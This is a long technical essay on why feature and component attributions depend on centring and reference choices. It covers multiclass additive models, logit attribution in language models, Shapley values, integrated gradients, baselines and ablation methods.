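Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* that we can add any function gᵢ(xᵢ) to the effects of feature i without changing a prediction, as long as we add the same function for every outcome.

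Suppose half of the applicants have low income, and the lender now predicts whether each applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. Here are two versions of the income effects.

| Income effect | On time | Late | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: low income | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| First version: high income | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second version: low income | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second version: high income | −1 | −2 | −3 |

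The second version adds 2 to every entry in the low-income row and subtracts 2 from every entry in the high-income row. If the other terms favour no outcome, both versions give a low-income applicant a 9 per cent chance of repaying on time and a high-income applicant a 67 per cent chance. But the effect on the "on time" logit rises with income in the first version and falls in the second.

Centring over the data cannot settle which version to use, because every effect in both versions already averages zero over the applicants. We need a second constraint, which makes the effects of each feature value sum to zero across the outcomes:

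fᵢ₁(xᵢ) + fᵢ₂(xᵢ) + … + fᵢₘ(xᵢ) = 0 for every value of xᵢ

We impose the sum-to-zero constraint by subtracting the average across outcomes at each feature value. In the second version, this average is 2 for low income and −2 for high income, so subtracting it gives the first version.

Centring over cases fixes the level of each curve, and centring over outcomes removes any curve that all the outcomes share. Applying both leaves exactly one version of the curves if every combination of feature values can occur. Neither step undoes the other, because the average of several curves that each average zero over the applicants also averages zero over the applicants.

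Without centring over outcomes, a contrast for a single outcome is no longer invariant, and a steep curve doesn't mean that the model uses the feature. If income had the same steep curve for all three outcomes, it would not affect the probabilities.

Centring over outcomes also depends on how the lender divides them. Suppose it splits "default" into partial and total default, gives each the income effects that default had, and lowers their intercepts so that their combined probability stays the same. The average effect of low income across outcomes rises from 0 to 0.25, so its contribution to late repayment falls from 0 to −0.25. Splitting an income band also changed the contributions when every band counted equally.

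### Six plots of the same predictions

Zhang, Tan and colleagues illustrate the problem with six models that have one feature and three outcomes, A, B and C. In one model the curves for all three outcomes rise, and in another they all fall. In others they have a large drop in the middle or oscillate. All six models make identical predictions, in which A becomes more likely as the feature increases and B and C become less likely. In one of the plots, A and B rise and only C falls, so an expert reading it would wrongly conclude that B becomes more likely.

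B's curve can rise while its probability falls because the other curves may rise faster. The slope of an outcome's log-probability is the slope of its own effect minus a probability-weighted average of the slopes for all outcomes:

slope of log pₖ = slope of fᵢₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ × slope of fᵢⱼ

With only two outcomes, a single log-odds curve avoids the difficulty, because the probability rises exactly where the curve does. Zhang, Tan and colleagues wanted readers to be able to interpret plots for several outcomes the same way, so they proposed two axioms.

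The axiom of monotonicity requires that, at each value of a feature, an outcome's curve not slope in the opposite direction to its log-probability, averaged over the cases with that value. The axiom of smoothness requires the version with the least quadratic variation, which is the sum of the squared slopes and squared jumps of all the curves. This is meant to remove artificial jumps, because readers often think a jump reflects something real, such as a change in people's lives at retirement.

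Their method, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), converts any fitted additive model with several outcomes as follows:

1. At each value of a feature, calculate the average slope of every outcome's log-probability.
2. Calculate the average slope of the effects across outcomes. Subtracting it from every curve would make the squared slopes as small as possible.
3. Check whether this subtraction would give any curve the wrong direction. If so, change the amount just enough to make that curve flat.
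4. Add up the resulting changes along the feature to get gᵢ, and add gᵢ to the effect for every outcome.

Step 3 always has a solution. For every outcome, the slope of the effect differs from the slope of the log-probability by the same amount. The two sets of slopes therefore put the outcomes in the same order, and shifting all the effects' slopes by some common amount makes their signs match those of the log-probabilities' slopes.

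Without step 3, API would simply centre the slopes over outcomes. To see what the step adds, suppose that the slopes for A, B and C are 3, 1 and −4 and that every case with this feature value has probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. The slopes already average zero, but B's log-probability has a slope of

1 − (0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 4) = −1.55

B's curve would therefore rise while its probability fell. API subtracts 1 from all three slopes, which makes them 2, 0 and −5. B's curve is now flat, although its probability is still falling. The axiom permits this because it rules out only opposite signs.

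A single curve can't match every case either. If C had a probability of 90 per cent and A and B had 5 per cent each, the same slopes would make B more likely. API's curves describe an average over cases, so an applicant's own probability may move in the opposite direction to the curve.

### Causes of infant death

Zhang, Tan and colleagues applied the method to nearly four million births in the United States in 2011. Their model had twelve outcomes: survival, ten leading causes of death and a category for all other causes. People usually plot such a model by choosing a base outcome, here survival, and subtracting its effects from those of every other outcome. This also leaves only one version of the curves, as reference coding does for categories.

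In these plots, the curves for all eleven categories of death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams. They also fell as the Apgar score, a rating of the newborn's condition, rose from 0 to 9. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

After API, the causes looked quite different. Deaths from respiratory distress and complications of preterm birth were more likely at low birthweights, but sudden unexpected infant death was only slightly more likely, and fatal accidents were less likely for the smallest babies. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms. The risk from respiratory distress, circulatory problems and neonatal haemorrhage peaked at Apgar scores of 3 to 4. Medical experts confirmed the birthweight patterns.

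The original plots were correct, but they showed the odds of each cause of death against survival, not the probability of each cause. Those odds can rise even when the cause becomes less likely. For example, if the chance of survival falls from 99 to 50 per cent and the chance of a fatal accident falls by a fifth, the odds of a fatal accident against survival rise by 58 per cent, because the chance of survival has fallen by a larger proportion.

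### Centring over the vocabulary

Attributions to a language model's components can also change while its probabilities stay the same. If we add the same vector v to every token's output vector u(t), each logit u(t)·h, where h is the final residual stream, changes by the same amount, v·h, so the probabilities don't change. But component j's direct logit attribution, u(t)·Δⱼ, changes by v·Δⱼ, and we can choose v to make this any number unless Δⱼ is zero.

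The usual remedy is to subtract the average output vector ū, taken over the whole vocabulary:

centred DLA(j, t) = (u(t) − ū)·Δⱼ

Adding v to every output vector also adds v to ū, so v cancels. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses this formula, with an additional factor for layer normalisation, as the starting point for UNPACK, a method that traces a prediction back through a model's components. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes the same subtraction when tracing a model's internal features.

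TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, can make the change when it loads a model. This option is on by default and changes the logits but not the log-probabilities, according to the source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026).

The library switches the option off for models with soft-capped logits. Soft-capping replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c) before softmax. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives 30 as the default value of c. With that value, logits of 10 and 0 differ by about 9.6 after capping, but logits of 30 and 20 differ by about 5.4. Adding 20 to both logits therefore changes the probabilities, which it would not do without capping.

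Vocabulary centring is a form of centring over outcomes. It doesn't make a component's contribution average zero over prompts, which would be centring over cases.

### Does the centred score measure a rise in probability?

Chen, Plaat and van Stein say that centring makes a component's score measure how much it "raises the target token's probability". We can test this with the formula for the slope of a log-probability. If a component adds a small amount δ(s) to the logit of each token s, then

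change in log p(t) ≈ δ(t) − Σₛ p(s)δ(s)

The formula subtracts an average weighted by the model's probabilities, whereas vocabulary centring gives every token equal weight. The two agree when all tokens are equally likely, but a language model usually assigns most of the probability to a few tokens.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, where A and B are equally likely and C has a probability of 0.002 per cent. A component adds 2 to the logits of A and B and subtracts 4 from C's. These changes average zero, so A's centred score is +2. But A's probability rises by only about 0.001 percentage points, because B's logit rises by the same amount and C had almost no probability to lose.

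*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centring a model's log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centring its logits, so a centred score measures exactly how much a token gains relative to the average log-probability in the vocabulary. Here the log-probabilities of A and B barely change while C's falls by about 6, so the average falls by about 2, giving A its score of +2. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a component can give every plausible token a high score by making thousands of implausible ones less likely.

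The centred score can have the opposite sign to the change in an outcome's probability. Suppose outcome A has a probability of 90 per cent, outcomes B and C have 5 per cent each, and a component adds 3, 1 and −4 to their respective logits. B's centred score is +1, but its probability falls to 0.7 per cent.

The slope formula can be inaccurate when contributions are large. If A, B and C start out equally likely, adding 2, 2 and −4 to their logits raises A's probability from 33 to 50 per cent. A's log-probability rises by 0.40, but the centred score and the slope formula both give 2. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that is exact for changes of any size. Like the slope formula, it subtracts a weighted average of the logit changes, but its weights combine each token's probabilities before and after the change.

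All these scores subtract some weighted average over the vocabulary:

score(j, t) = u(t)·Δⱼ − Σₛ w(s) u(s)·Δⱼ

Any fixed weights that sum to 1 make the score invariant, because v cancels. The weights act as a reference distribution over tokens, and different weights suit different questions. When C is very unlikely, different weights give A the following scores for the component that adds 2, 2 and −4.

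| Weights | A's score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 2 | A's gain on the average log-probability |
| The model's probabilities | 0.0001 | The initial rate at which A's log-probability rises |
| All on B | 0 | A's gain on B |
| All on C | 6 | A's gain on C |

Probability weights are closest to what Chen, Plaat and van Stein describe, but they are less convenient because they depend on the outputs of all the other components. The same component can therefore write the same vector on two prompts and get different scores. With equal weights, it gets the same score on both if the layer normalisation scale is also the same.

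### Comparing two named tokens

Putting all the weight on one other token gives a logit difference. For tokens A and B, component j contributes

(u(A) − u(B))·Δⱼ

A contribution to the difference between two tokens' logits is invariant because adding v to both output vectors doesn't change the difference. Zhang, Tan and colleagues show that increasing this difference by δ multiplies the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by exp(δ). This holds for contributions of any size and doesn't depend on the other tokens.

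Logit differences suit tasks with two natural candidates. Chen, Plaat and van Stein use one in which the model reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should continue with "Alice". If a component contributes 0.7 to the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob", it roughly doubles the odds of "Alice" against "Bob", with the other contributions held fixed.

The logit difference between "Alice" and "Bob" omits any effect a component has on both names equally. Suppose the two names have a combined probability of 1 per cent, and a component adds 5 to both of their logits and nothing to any other token's. Their combined probability rises to 60 per cent, so the component is largely responsible for the model answering with a name, yet it contributes zero to the logit difference. A component can also contribute positively to the difference without making "Alice" more likely.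 For example, a component that lowers the logit of "Alice" by 1 and that of "Bob" by 3 contributes +2, even if both names lose probability to other words.

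## Do attributions to inputs have the same ambiguity?

Unlike an additive model, a deep network or a large ensemble of trees doesn't have separate terms for its features, so attribution methods build a sum for each prediction, with one number per feature. In most methods, these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its output for some reference point. Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that every additive method needs a reference point, even if it is unstated.

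The comparison determines the constant, as a constraint does in an additive model. When the model is additive, two of the most widely used methods reproduce the two constraints that statisticians use. Shapley values make each effect average zero, and integrated gradients makes each effect zero at a chosen input.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The best-known version is SHAP, a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

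Let v(T) be the model's average output when the features in a set T keep the values of the case at hand and all the others vary as they do in the reference distribution. We add the features one at a time and credit each with the change in v when it joins. The change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of feature i is an average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(T and i) − v(T)]

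Here T contains the features that joined before i. SHAP fills in the missing values from a background data set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different background data set changes the quantity that the software estimates.

Suppose the model is additive and the features are independent, and let mⱼ be the average of fⱼ over the reference distribution. Then

v(T) = β₀ + (sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) for j in T) + (sum of mⱼ for j not in T)

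When feature i joins, only its own term changes, from mᵢ to fᵢ(xᵢ). This happens in every order, so

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mᵢ

This is the centred effect. The Shapley values for the applicant with middle income and high debt, measured against all applicants, are therefore +0.1 for income and −1.0 for debt, the same as in the lender's centred chart. They add up to −0.9, the gap between her score of −1 and the average of −0.1.

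In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) checked the match in practice. They trained an additive model on travel data and ran SHAP on it as if its terms were unknown. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

Shapley values can treat two features differently even when the model treats them alike. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ and each feature is 1 or 2, but x₁ is 2 in 90 per cent of cases and x₂ is 2 in only 50 per cent. When both are 2, x₁ gets an attribution of 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi considered this kind of result a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, because the feature value farther from its own mean does more to move the output away from the output's mean.

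### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which compares the input x with a single baseline input b. It follows the straight line from b to x and accumulates the part of the output's change that comes from each feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In an additive model, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is just the slope of fᵢ. Accumulating a curve's slope from bᵢ to xᵢ gives the difference in its height, so

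IGᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ)

This is the effect shifted so that it is zero at the baseline value. The lender's income bands have no slope, but we can join them with any smooth curve, because only the two end points matter. If the baseline is a person with high income and low debt, the applicant's income gets 1 − 3 = −2 and her debt gets −2 − 0 = −2.

| Compared with | Score of the comparison | Income | Debt | Sum |
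|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, on average | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Those who just passed, on average | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| A person with high income and low debt | 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| A person with low income and low debt | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

For an additive model, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions when they use the same reference. Shapley values also give −2 and −2 if the reference distribution consists only of the person with high income and low debt. Integrated gradients gives +0.1 and −1.0 if we average it over baselines drawn from all applicants. Both methods use only the model's outputs and the reference, so moving a constant from the income effect to the debt effect doesn't change the attributions. This removes the decomposition ambiguity, but someone still has to choose the reference.

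### Sharing an interaction

When features interact, Shapley values divide each joint effect equally. If the features are independent and f_S is the purified effect of a set of features S, then, as both Park and colleagues and Bordt and von Luxburg set out,

φᵢ = sum of f_S(x_S) / |S| over all sets S that contain i

where |S| is the number of features in the set. Take the lender that awards 4 points for high income with low debt and nothing otherwise, with all four groups equally common. For someone with high income and low debt, the income effect, the debt effect and the joint effect are each 1. Income therefore gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and so does debt. The total of 3 is the gap between the score of 4 and the average of 1.

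Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide an interaction differently even when they use the same baseline, which fixes the total to divide. For F = x₁x₂², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, whereas Shapley values give 1/2 to each.

Combining all these effects into one number per feature also hides how the model behaves. If F = x₁x₂ and the features are independent with mean zero, both features have an attribution of zero at the input (2, 0). But raising x₂ to 1 would raise the output by 2.

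Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe many attribution methods in terms of two choices: how to fill in absent features, and how much of each interaction to credit to a feature. They illustrate the second choice with a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the score when added to an otherwise empty sentence. However, its Shapley value is positive because it interacts strongly and positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

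### When features are correlated

When features are correlated, we can average over the absent ones in two ways. Marginal averaging draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the values of the features we keep. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that share the kept features' values.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, and ignores postcode. Half the applicants own a home, and all the homeowners live in postcode A while everyone else lives in postcode B. A homeowner's output of 1 is 0.5 above average. Marginal averaging attributes all of this difference to home ownership, because fixing the postcode doesn't change the average output. Under conditional averaging, knowing either feature tells us that the output is 1. Whichever feature is added first gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25, even though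 the model ignores postcode.

Janzing and colleagues give an example of the same form and argue for marginal averaging on causal grounds. The inputs typed into a program cause its output, and typing in a different postcode doesn't change what the program receives for home ownership, so we don't need to know how postcode and home ownership are related in the world. SHAP's original theory used conditional averages, and its software used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are the right quantity and that it is a mistake to try to bring them closer to the conditional ones.

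*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the related objection that, under conditional averaging, adding a redundant feature changes the other features' credit. If the lender also recorded a district code that always matched the postcode, each of the three features would get about 0.17. Home ownership would lose a third of its credit although the model hadn't changed.

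Marginal averaging also has a drawback, because it runs the model on homeowners in postcode B, who don't exist. Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside. The choice should depend on the purpose, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued for linear models. A regulator who wants to know whether the formula uses postcode needs marginal averaging, while one who worries that home ownership reveals an applicant's postcode may learn something from the conditional version.

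Fumagalli and colleagues measured how much correlation between features affects attributions. They simulated four features, only three of which affected the outcome, and fitted a model of the correct form. When the features were uncorrelated, the attributions were the same whether absent features were replaced with a fixed baseline, averaged marginally or averaged conditionally. When every pair had a correlation of 0.9, conditional averaging gave the irrelevant feature about as much credit as each of the other three when each was added first.

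Newer work tries to account for correlation without conditional averages. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) use a version of the functional ANOVA that allows dependent features, and again divide each joint effect equally. The result equals the usual Shapley values when the features are independent. This version requires each effect to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. The centred effects of an additive model already meet that condition, so a feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution unless other features determine it exactly. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also favours replacing conditional averages with projections that account for dependence.

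### Do attributions predict behaviour?

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such predictions can be no better than guessing when the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

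The proof makes two assumptions:

- Part of the reference distribution lies outside the small range of feature values that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and has that number as the feature's attribution. Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The rule's guaranteed rate of correct answers for models whose output rises and its guaranteed rate for models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

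In the lender's model, middle income contributes +0.1, and moving to high income would add 2 points. A second lender with the same applicants might award 1.2 points for low income, 1 for middle and 0 for high. The average is then 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, so middle income again contributes +0.1, but moving to high income would lower the applicant's score by 1 point. The attribution compares middle income with the average, whereas the applicant needs to know the difference between middle and high income.

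These are worst-case results, and trained networks might behave more predictably. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested how well attributions could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10 per cent of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero for every feature than with a baseline of every feature's minimum, although both were often near chance.

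Attributions can still support some conclusions despite the theorems. The theorems don't apply if the model is known to be linear, and the gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorems also cover only conclusions drawn from the attribution at one input. In an additive model, subtracting the attributions for two values of a feature gives the contrast between those values, if both attributions use the same reference.

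The most direct route is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. If the feature can move the output by at least ε within a range of width δ, then n random trials detect this with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a probability of 92 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features must change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features at the same settings need about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90 per cent.

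*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines disagreement between similar models, a different source of unreliability. Its experiment used ten variants of DistilBERT, a small language model, each made by adding slight random noise to the attention weights. The variants' rankings of the words in a sentence had an average correlation of only 0.637. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence and doesn't extend its theorem about correlated features to language models.

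### Baselines in large networks

Attributions may be better at predicting the effect of replacing an input with the baseline, since they divide up the change this replacement causes. Liang and colleagues designed DeltaTrace for this question. They keep a language model's response fixed, replace the prompt tokens under study with the token that normally marks the end of a text, and measure how much less likely the response becomes. Each prompt token gets a positive or negative share of that change.

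Tests of DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B used 1,243 examples from 13 tasks and removed the tokens with the highest attributions first. A lower score means the response lost support faster. DeltaTrace had the lowest average score among seven methods on ten of the tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best method, FlashTrace. When the model had to retrieve information for eight separate keys, FlashTrace did better, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.429 for DeltaTrace.

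Deletion tests also need a replacement value, and the choice can determine which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, ResNet50, using over 2,000 images. The ranking changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, and it was similarly unstable on a more recent type of image model.

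They prove that the same thing happens in a linear model. Setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so the best ranking uses that product, as integrated gradients with a zero baseline does. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the best ranking uses the plain gradient. A good result on a deletion test may therefore mean only that the method and the test share a baseline.

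In language models, it is hard to say what should represent an absent word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates for one model: a vector of zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average of all the token vectors. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tried integrated gradients starting from the vector of zeros. The path passed through vectors unlike any the model was trained on, and the large gradients there dominated the result. Words early in the prompt got far too much credit, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

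Nguyen's (2026) *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* shows that the baseline is only one of the things to specify. A language model generates one token at a time, and its earlier tokens become part of its input. Nguyen applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions. When all the text before the next token could receive credit, the model's own words got 29 per cent of the attribution and the question got 25 per cent. This result could be misread as showing that the prompt mattered little. To find out which part of the prompt led to a word, one must hold the earlier output fixed and divide the credit among the prompt tokens only.

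Completeness was also unreliable in this model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The selection of subnetworks changed along the path from the baseline, and the sum of the attributions was then far from the change in the score. Holding the selection fixed reduced the error substantially.

### A principled baseline, or one that fits the question?

Some researchers look for a baseline that represents missing information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends an input for which the model's prediction is near zero, such as a black image. Picard and colleagues require a baseline to remove information without producing images unlike the model's training images. None of the existing baselines they tested met both requirements, and the classifier confidently assigned most images that consisted only of baseline to an object class. They propose an artificial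 image, optimised so that the activations in the network's penultimate layer are zero.

The strongest case for a principled baseline is a model that learns one in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token came to represent a lack of information. Integrated gradients can then start from masked input, which appeared constantly in training. Ordinary language models, which predict the next token, have no such baseline.

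Choosing a baseline with a neutral prediction still doesn't determine the attributions. In the lender's model, a person with middle income and low debt scores 1, and so does a person with high income and high debt. Our applicant scores 2 points less than either. Her debt explains the whole gap if the baseline is the first person, but her income does if it is the second. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that certain sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, after others had found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. But those axioms select a method for a given baseline, and don't determine which of these two people the lender should use.

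Alternatively, we can choose the baseline to fit the question. Janzing and colleagues observe that asking how responsible an input is for an output makes sense only if we say what the input should be instead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it specifies the question. The paper also warns that a physical system may never be in its average state, which can be a problem for a model trained only on real states.

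That warning shows how the two views are compatible. A refused applicant who asks what separated her from successful applicants needs a comparison with them, not with a blank input. The search for principled baselines addresses whether the model's output on the chosen comparison input is meaningful. The lender's model gives a meaningful output for any real applicant. For a language model without a learned blank input, a safer comparison is often the same prompt with one name or fact replaced by a plausible alternative.

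## Do attributions to heads, layers and neurons have the same ambiguity?

Attributions to components also need a baseline. If an attention head contributes 0.2 to a logit under direct logit attribution, that 0.2 is measured relative to the head outputting a vector of zeros. But a head may write much the same vector on every prompt, and we can move that fixed part elsewhere in the network without changing what the network does.

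### A mean and a deviation

Let Δⱼ(x) be the vector that component j adds to the residual stream on prompt x, and let mⱼ be its average over a chosen set of prompts. Then

Δⱼ(x) = mⱼ + dⱼ(x)

where the deviation dⱼ(x) averages zero over those prompts. Now build a second network in which the component writes only dⱼ(x), and a bias (a fixed vector added on every prompt) supplies mⱼ at the same point in the stream. Every later component reads the same sum as before. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including prompts outside the chosen set.

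The component's attribution for a token t does change, because it has a fixed part and a varying part:

u(t)·Δⱼ(x) = u(t)·mⱼ + u(t)·dⱼ(x)

Suppose a head in the first network adds 3.0 to the logit of "Paris" on average and 3.5 on the current prompt. A chart of the first network shows +3.5 for the head, while a chart of the second shows +0.5 for the head and +3.0 for the bias. If the head adds 2.8 on another prompt, the contrast between the prompts is 0.7 in both networks. As in the additive model, moving a constant into the bias changes the level but not the contrast.

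Vocabulary centring doesn't settle this, because a head that favours "Paris" equally on every prompt keeps its full score.

The split affects how we read ablation experiments. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes both its average and its deviation from that average, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used trivia questions to identify a handful of heads in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then zeroed them. The model's scores fell to 0 on three mathematics and science benchmarks, including both years tested of one of them. Zeroing alone cannot show whether the model needed information from these heads or only their average output.

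### The value bias of an attention head

In many models, part of a head's output is exactly constant, and the weights alone show it. A head reads a value vector vₛ from each position s in the text and averages these vectors using attention weights αₛ, which sum to 1. Some models first add a fixed vector b, the value bias, to every value. If W is the matrix that maps the result back to the residual stream, the head writes

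Σₛ αₛ(vₛ + b)W = Σₛ αₛvₛW + bW

The second term is the same wherever the head attends, because the weights on b always add up to 1. For example, suppose two positions have values of 1 and 3, the bias is 5 and W is 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the head writes 1.6 + 5 = 6.6. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it writes 2.6 + 5 = 7.6.

An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs and usually has an output bias. We can therefore set every head's value bias to zero and add all the bW terms to the layer's bias. TransformerLens, which also centres output vectors over the vocabulary, makes this change by default when it loads a model. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* says that the value bias "has nothing to do with the head" and is just a constant in the layer's output.

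Folding the value bias into the layer does not centre the head's output. In the example, the head still writes 1.6 or 2.6, which average 2.1 if both cases are equally common. According to the same documentation, heads often use the first position in a text as a resting position. A head that usually attends there may write nearly the same vector on most prompts even without a value bias.

Folding also changes the effect of setting a head to zero, even though the network is the same. Before folding, zeroing the head in the first case removes 6.6. After folding, it removes only 1.6, because the other 5 now belongs to the layer. Replacing the head's output with its average avoids this problem. Before folding, 6.6 becomes 7.1, and after folding, 1.6 becomes 2.1, so the stream changes by 0.5 either way.

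### What counts as absent?

An additive model's predictions don't determine how much of a score came from income, but a trained network's weights determine exactly what vector each component adds to the residual stream on each prompt. A researcher can record that vector. The attribution is still ambiguous because it depends on what we assume the stream would have contained if the component had been absent.

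Components add to the residual stream, so replacing an output with zeros is the same as deleting the component, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Replacing it with its mean is the same as substituting a bias for the component. Zero is the obvious reference value, but the rest of the network was not trained to work with the component deleted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", with no reason to expect it to represent a neutral state.

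Researchers mostly choose among four replacements.

| Ablation | What the component writes instead | What happens to the mean and the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Both disappear |
| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | The mean stays and the deviation disappears |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | The mean stays and another prompt's deviation replaces this one's |
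| Optimal | The constant that least disturbs the model's predictions | The deviation disappears and the best constant replaces the mean |

Moving a constant from a component's output to a bias doesn't change the result of mean, resample or optimal ablation, because the replacement value shifts by the same amount. Only zero ablation depends on how we write the network down. The other three depend on a set of prompts, just as centring an applicant's income effect depends on a population. For heads and neurons, we must also choose whether to average over all positions in the text or only over matching ones.

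### Why later layers matter

For a linear readout, where a component's output goes straight to the logits without rescaling, we can separate the two parts exactly. Mean ablation lowers the logit of t by u(t)·dⱼ(x), the centred attribution, and resampling lowers it by the same amount on average. The constant part adds u(t)·mⱼ on every prompt, whatever the rest of the network does.

But later layers are not linear. Suppose a component writes +2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later MLP computes the absolute value, so its result is always 2. The component's mean is 0, so both mean and zero ablation change the result to 0, which never occurs in normal use. Resampling the component's output leaves the result at 2, and so does replacing the output with the best constant, which can be either +2 or −2. Mean ablation would suggest that the component carries important information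 about the prompt, while resampling correctly shows that the MLP uses only the size of the signal, which never varies.

We can still move the mean to a bias exactly in such a network, because later layers receive the same total. But we can no longer give the mean and the deviation separate shares of the final output, because the effect of one depends on the other.

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem even for components that write directly to the final sum. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. *further comments*, a set of notes for TransformerLens users, points out that doubling the input to this step therefore leaves its output unchanged. Suppose component A writes 3 in one direction and component B writes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The stream has length 5, so A's contribution after division is 0.6. If we delete B,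 the length falls to 3 and A's contribution rises to 1, although A's output has not changed.

Normalisation also makes a constant vector's contribution vary between prompts. Suppose a component always writes a vector that would add 6 to some logit before normalisation. If the model divides by 2 on one prompt and by 3 on another, the component contributes 3 and then 2. Centring the vectors before the division gives the component 0 on both prompts, while centring the contributions after the division gives +0.5 and −0.5. Researchers usually hold the divisor at the value it had on the original prompt. *Further comments* calls this mostly acceptable, but says it deserves more thought when the components under study make up a good fraction of the stream's size.

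### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation to address this difficulty. They start by asking how well the model could have performed a task without the component. Any replacement value may hurt performance in two ways. It deletes the information the component would have conveyed about the prompt, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing.

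In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the classifier only lost this information, it should assign each label a probability of one half. But if we insert the component's output from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and the extra error comes from the false information we inserted.

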